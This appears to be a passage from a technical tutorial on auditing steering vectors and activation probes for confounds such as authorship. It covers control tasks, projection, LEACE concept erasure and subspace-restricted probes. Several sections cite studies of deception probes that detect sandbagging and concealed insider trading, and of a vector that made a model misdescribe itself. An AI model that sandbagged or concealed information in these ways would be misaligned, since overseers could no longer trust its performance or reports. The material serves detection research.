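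A researcher can check what a direction encodes, with almost no extra work, by changing the token position where activations are extracted. At the last token of the prompt, the activations are identical on both sides because A and B answered the same prompts. The difference in means there must be zero, and any other result means that the prompts differ. The researcher then extracts activations at the first few tokens of the replies. If a direction separates the classes almost perfectly there, before either reply has agreed or disagreed, it probably encodes how each model tends to begin its replies.

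Averaging activations over different tokens can reverse a result. The LessWrong post *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different* put sandbagging responses, in which a model deliberately underperforms, into a fixed answer template. The template raised probe AUROC by 0.207 when activations were averaged over the whole response, but lowered it by 0.192 when they were averaged over only the last four tokens. A conclusion that changes sign like this is too fragile to rely on, though the choice of tokens may not be the only cause, because each version had its own probe.

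### Check what the model does in its own words

The last test of a steering vector is open-ended conversation. The researcher subtracts v while the target model replies to new users, some of whom make correct claims. If the model rejects those claims too, v encodes agreement in general. The researcher should also train a classifier to distinguish A's firm replies from B's and run it on the steered output. If subtracting v makes the target write more like B, v encodes whether A or B wrote a reply.

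Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the side effects of steering into three kinds: loss of general ability, changes to closely related behaviour, and changes to that related behaviour under unusual conditions. They steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. With a difference-in-means vector, Llama 8B's safety score on harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. When the same requests came with jailbreak prompts, it fell from 0.55 to 0.27. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be to test the steered model on users who are right but argue in ways absent from the training data.

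In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) test steering vectors on problems the model already solves. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct judged whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and it never answered "contradiction". A vector built from its successes and failures appeared to fix this completely when they applied it only to contradictions. When they applied it to statements that do follow, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called most of them contradictions. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the score of the output label had the same effect as the vector.

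Some of that damage may come from steering too strongly. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without harming the other answers, but their table lists perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. They ran the main test at a higher strength, 1.5. A researcher should repeat these checks across a range of strengths before attributing the damage to the direction.

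The open-ended test can also show that a vector encodes more than its label describes. When Ackerman and Panickssery used their self-recognition vector in free conversation, it affected more than claims of authorship. It could also make the model claim to be something it wasn't, or change whether the model used itself as an example.

### What control tasks can and can't detect

Control tasks are a well-known test of probes, but they address a different problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a flexible probe might learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. They assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe has to memorize them. They define

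selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on real labels was no better evidence about the activations, because it could learn random labels almost as well.

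Later researchers disputed the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control gives each word a fixed tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method did well on random tags. That result would make it the least selective method, although other tests suggested the opposite.

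A difference in means can barely fit random labels, which is the problem control tasks detect. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes it as parameter-free, because no training adjusts its weights to fit the labels. If the researcher labels the replies at random, the two averages are nearly equal and the resulting direction scores about 0.5 on new replies. Subtracting 0.5 from the worked example's scores on the original kind of data gives a selectivity of 0.49 for the confounded direction and 0.26 for the clean one. The control task ranks the wrong direction higher because the activations do contain information about authorship.

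Judging a direction by how well it separates the classes has the same weakness. Braun found that better separation predicted more reliable steering across 36 datasets, but a difference in authorship between the classes also increases separation.

A control is more useful if it preserves the suspected confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it when the researchers insert them elsewhere. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. For the controls, the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen.

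For the sycophancy vector, the researcher would shuffle labels only among replies by the same author. This changes no labels in the original dataset, because all of A's replies have one label and all of B's have the other. The control therefore scores exactly as well as the real direction, which reveals the confound.

Shuffling all the labels can mislead in another way. The resulting vector is short, but it tends to lie along the directions in which activations vary most, and these may include the confound. Yuan and Vlachos rescaled a vector from shuffled labels and found that it flipped every answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", just as their real vector had. The vector's length before rescaling shows how large a difference the data contained.

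### Cross, regenerate or vary the sources

If v fails the audit, the best correction is to collect new data with both kinds of reply from both models. The researcher can then average the differences within each source, as in the earlier algebra. This crossed design also works for other confounds. Devbunova crossed context with format, and von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from obedience with true answers that disobey an instruction.

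Crossing removes only the properties the researcher thought to cross. It can also fail if one model is bad at one side of the contrast. For example, if model B's attempts at sycophancy are stiff and reluctant, its half of the data will be weaker and may contain reluctance.

Alternatively, the target model can write both sides of the contrast. This removes both the second author and the foreign text, but it introduces other confounds, covered at the end of this section.

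An easier option is to use many sources on each side. Suppose the difference between two randomly chosen models typically has length 3, as in the worked example. If nine models write the sycophantic replies and nine others write the firm ones, the source differences partly average out, leaving a difference with a typical length of 3/√9 = 1. The vector's cosine with c rises from 0.32 to 0.71. Balancing the sources works better. If just two models each write half of the replies on both sides, the cosine is 1. Using many sources also doesn't help with a property that every source on one side shares, such as an instruction to flatter the user.

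### Project out the source direction

When new data isn't available for both sides, the researcher can remove the part of v along a known nuisance direction, as Ackerman and Panickssery did with letters and pronouns. If ŝ is the source-only direction scaled to length 1, this gives

v′ = v − (v·ŝ)·ŝ

Xenos and colleagues tried this with their planted topic. The skewed data had lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and deleting the topic direction raised it to 0.583. This is close to the best case, because the topic labels were known and the confound was a single direction.

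Their own method needs no topic labels. It finds directions along which examples of the target concept vary a lot and examples of other concepts vary little, then keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along those directions. This scored 0.543. It would help less with the sycophancy vector, because if A wrote only sycophantic replies, the method could keep A's style as part of the concept.

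Projection also removes part of the concept whenever the two directions overlap. Suppose c = (1, 0) and the source effect is now s = (1.8, 2.4), which still has length 3 but has a cosine of 0.6 with c. Then v = (2.8, 2.4) and ŝ = (0.6, 0.8), so v·ŝ = 3.6 and

v′ = (2.8, 2.4) − 3.6·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The remaining vector no longer has a source component, but it has also lost everything that sycophancy had in common with the source. Its length is 0.8, and its cosine with c is 0.8. In general, both numbers equal √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between c and s.

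| Cosine between concept and source | Length left, and cosine with the concept | AUROC within one source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

A small overlap between the "source" direction and sycophancy does little harm, but a large one is likely if A is the more deferential model even when it stands firm, because the "source" direction then contains sycophancy. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) projects the content of each question out of its steering vectors and has to assume that this content barely overlaps with the behaviour.

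Using a trained probe's weights as the nuisance direction is risky. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe puts weight on features correlated with its target even in a set-up designed to favour the right ones, so deleting the probe's direction can damage those correlated features. The difference in means between A's and B's firm replies is safer, because the level of sycophancy is the same in both sets.

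Perpendicular vectors can still affect the same behaviour. Goyal and Daumé tested a method that makes the vector for mistaken refusals perpendicular to the vector for justified ones. With this method, Llama 8B's safety score under jailbreaks still fell by 0.25, almost as much as with the ordinary difference in means.

### Linear concept erasure

Projection changes one vector. Linear concept erasure changes all the activations, so that no linear probe trained on them afterwards can use the nuisance property. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when every class of the property has the same average activation. It then derives the smallest change that makes the averages equal:

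r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − h̄)

Here h̄ is the overall average and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the property after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With only two sources, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁺(h − h̄)] / (δᵀΣ⁺δ)

where δ is the difference between the two sources' averages, Σ is the covariance of all the activations and Σ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a generalized inverse. The fraction estimates how much of the source is present in a text, using a direction that avoids noisy dimensions, and the formula subtracts that amount of δ.

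On the original sycophancy dataset, LEACE would erase everything of interest. There, v is the difference between A's and B's averages, so making those averages equal also makes the sycophantic and firm averages equal.

Partial confounding leads to a subtler failure, which He and colleagues prove in general. Suppose A wrote 90% of the sycophantic replies and 10% of the firm ones, and B wrote the rest. Let c′ and s′ be the effects of sycophancy and source after erasure. A's average now differs from B's by s′ + 0.8c′, because A's replies are also more often sycophantic. LEACE sets this sum to zero, so

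s′ = −0.8c′

Either both effects disappear, or the source effect remains within each class with its sign reversed. In the second case, a linear probe for the source would find nothing in the pooled data, but a sycophancy score would still depend on who wrote the reply. SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the correlation with the concept, can't avoid this either.

He and colleagues instead equalize the sources' averages separately for positive and negative examples. They tested this on embeddings of chest X-rays, where the concept was a collapsed lung and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat one. Their method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE. Within each diagnosis, the embeddings retained about as much information about the tube as with LEACE. The same algebra applies to language-model activations, but the experimental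 results may not carry over.

This version needs both kinds of reply from both models. With enough replies, a researcher who only wants a steering vector can average the within-source differences and skip erasure. Erasure is more useful for training probes on existing data. Its guarantee covers linear probes on the data used to fit it. The error on new data grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples, so a few hundred replies are too few for several thousand dimensions.

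### Restrict the probe to a few directions

The methods above require the researcher to name the nuisance. Another approach restricts a probe to a small part of activation space that is likely to contain the concept. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They found the 100 directions of greatest variance in the training activations, then looked for subsets of these on which a probe transferred well.

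A probe can transfer better to new kinds of deception when it uses only a small subset of directions. A probe on all dimensions scored 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Using labelled examples of the new deception to choose about 15 directions, while still training the probe's weights only on role-play, raised the scores to 0.929 and 0.832. The directions with the largest weights in the original probe did not transfer better than the full activations, so the probe had relied on the wrong ones.

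To choose directions without examples from the new setting, the researchers showed a language model the training texts that scored highest and lowest on each direction. The language model described the contrast and rated how well it would generalize. A probe on the 19 top-rated directions scored 0.881 on insider trading, closing 78% of the gap to the best subset, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. On a third test, the ordinary probe already did well and the selection made little difference. The results come from one probed model and one training set, and the researchers didn't test whether that model uses the chosen directions.

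Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, derive their directions from personas. For sycophancy, they had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as five sycophantic personas, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, as five blunt ones, such as a critic and a skeptic, and as its default assistant. They averaged the activations for each persona and found the three directions along which the personas differed most. A probe's input is then only an activation's three coordinates along those directions.

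Across five sycophancy and five deception datasets, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones for most pairs of training and test sets. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred badly. Some scores fell when the training and test data came from the same dataset, as we would expect if the ordinary probes had been using that dataset's quirks. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups with poor transfer between them, and the persona coordinates improved that transfer too. Results were similar in an 8-billion-parameter model.

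Reducing the vector in the audit to three coordinates would discard most differences between A and B that are unrelated to personas. A difference in warmth would probably remain, because warmth also separates a flatterer from a critic. The personas also came from instructions, so the coordinates may partly represent acting a role. A researcher should rerun the within-source and swapped tests after any of these corrections.

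### Why on-policy data isn't enough

If the target model writes every reply, the difference in authorship disappears, but the replies still have to fall into two classes. Opposed system prompts can produce those classes, but they add an instruction to one side, and Noël's 36 framings showed that the wording of any one pair of prompts can dominate a direction.

Baez and colleagues avoided opposing instructions by letting the target models respond freely to users' objections and sorting the replies afterwards. Their data still wasn't entirely on-policy, because GPT-5-mini wrote the assistant's first answer in each conversation and later trimmed the target model's reply to the part that best showed whether the model had given in.

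Sorting also lets the judge influence the direction, as in the persona-vector recipe. Baez and colleagues used GPT-5, which agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 examples. If the judge mislabels 12% of each class at random, the difference in means shrinks to 1 − 0.12 − 0.12 = 76% of its length but keeps its direction. If it mostly mislabels curt concessions as firm, the vector also includes a contrast between effusive and curt replies.

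A confound can come from the model's own behaviour, even when no judge is involved. Yuan and Vlachos built their vector from the target model's own successes and failures, but nearly all the successes were on one type of problem and nearly all the failures on the other. A model may also give in mainly on obscure topics. The researcher can control for topic by comparing replies to the same prompt.

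Such comparisons are difficult when the behaviour is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on between 1 and 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers. But if the positives come from only one or two situations, the probe may learn to detect the situation instead of the behaviour.

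Generating more positives with another model brings the original problem back. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but increasing them tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, and they suspect that the probes had begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Only the positives contained its text, so having it rewrite an equal share of the negatives would remove that difference.

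*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) used synthetic text for both sides of the contrast. Another model wrote pairs of reasoning transcripts in the target's style, using real excerpts as a guide, and the researchers trained probes only on these pairs. On the target's own reasoning, the probes could track a decision as it formed, but they gave no information about what the model would decide before the reasoning began.
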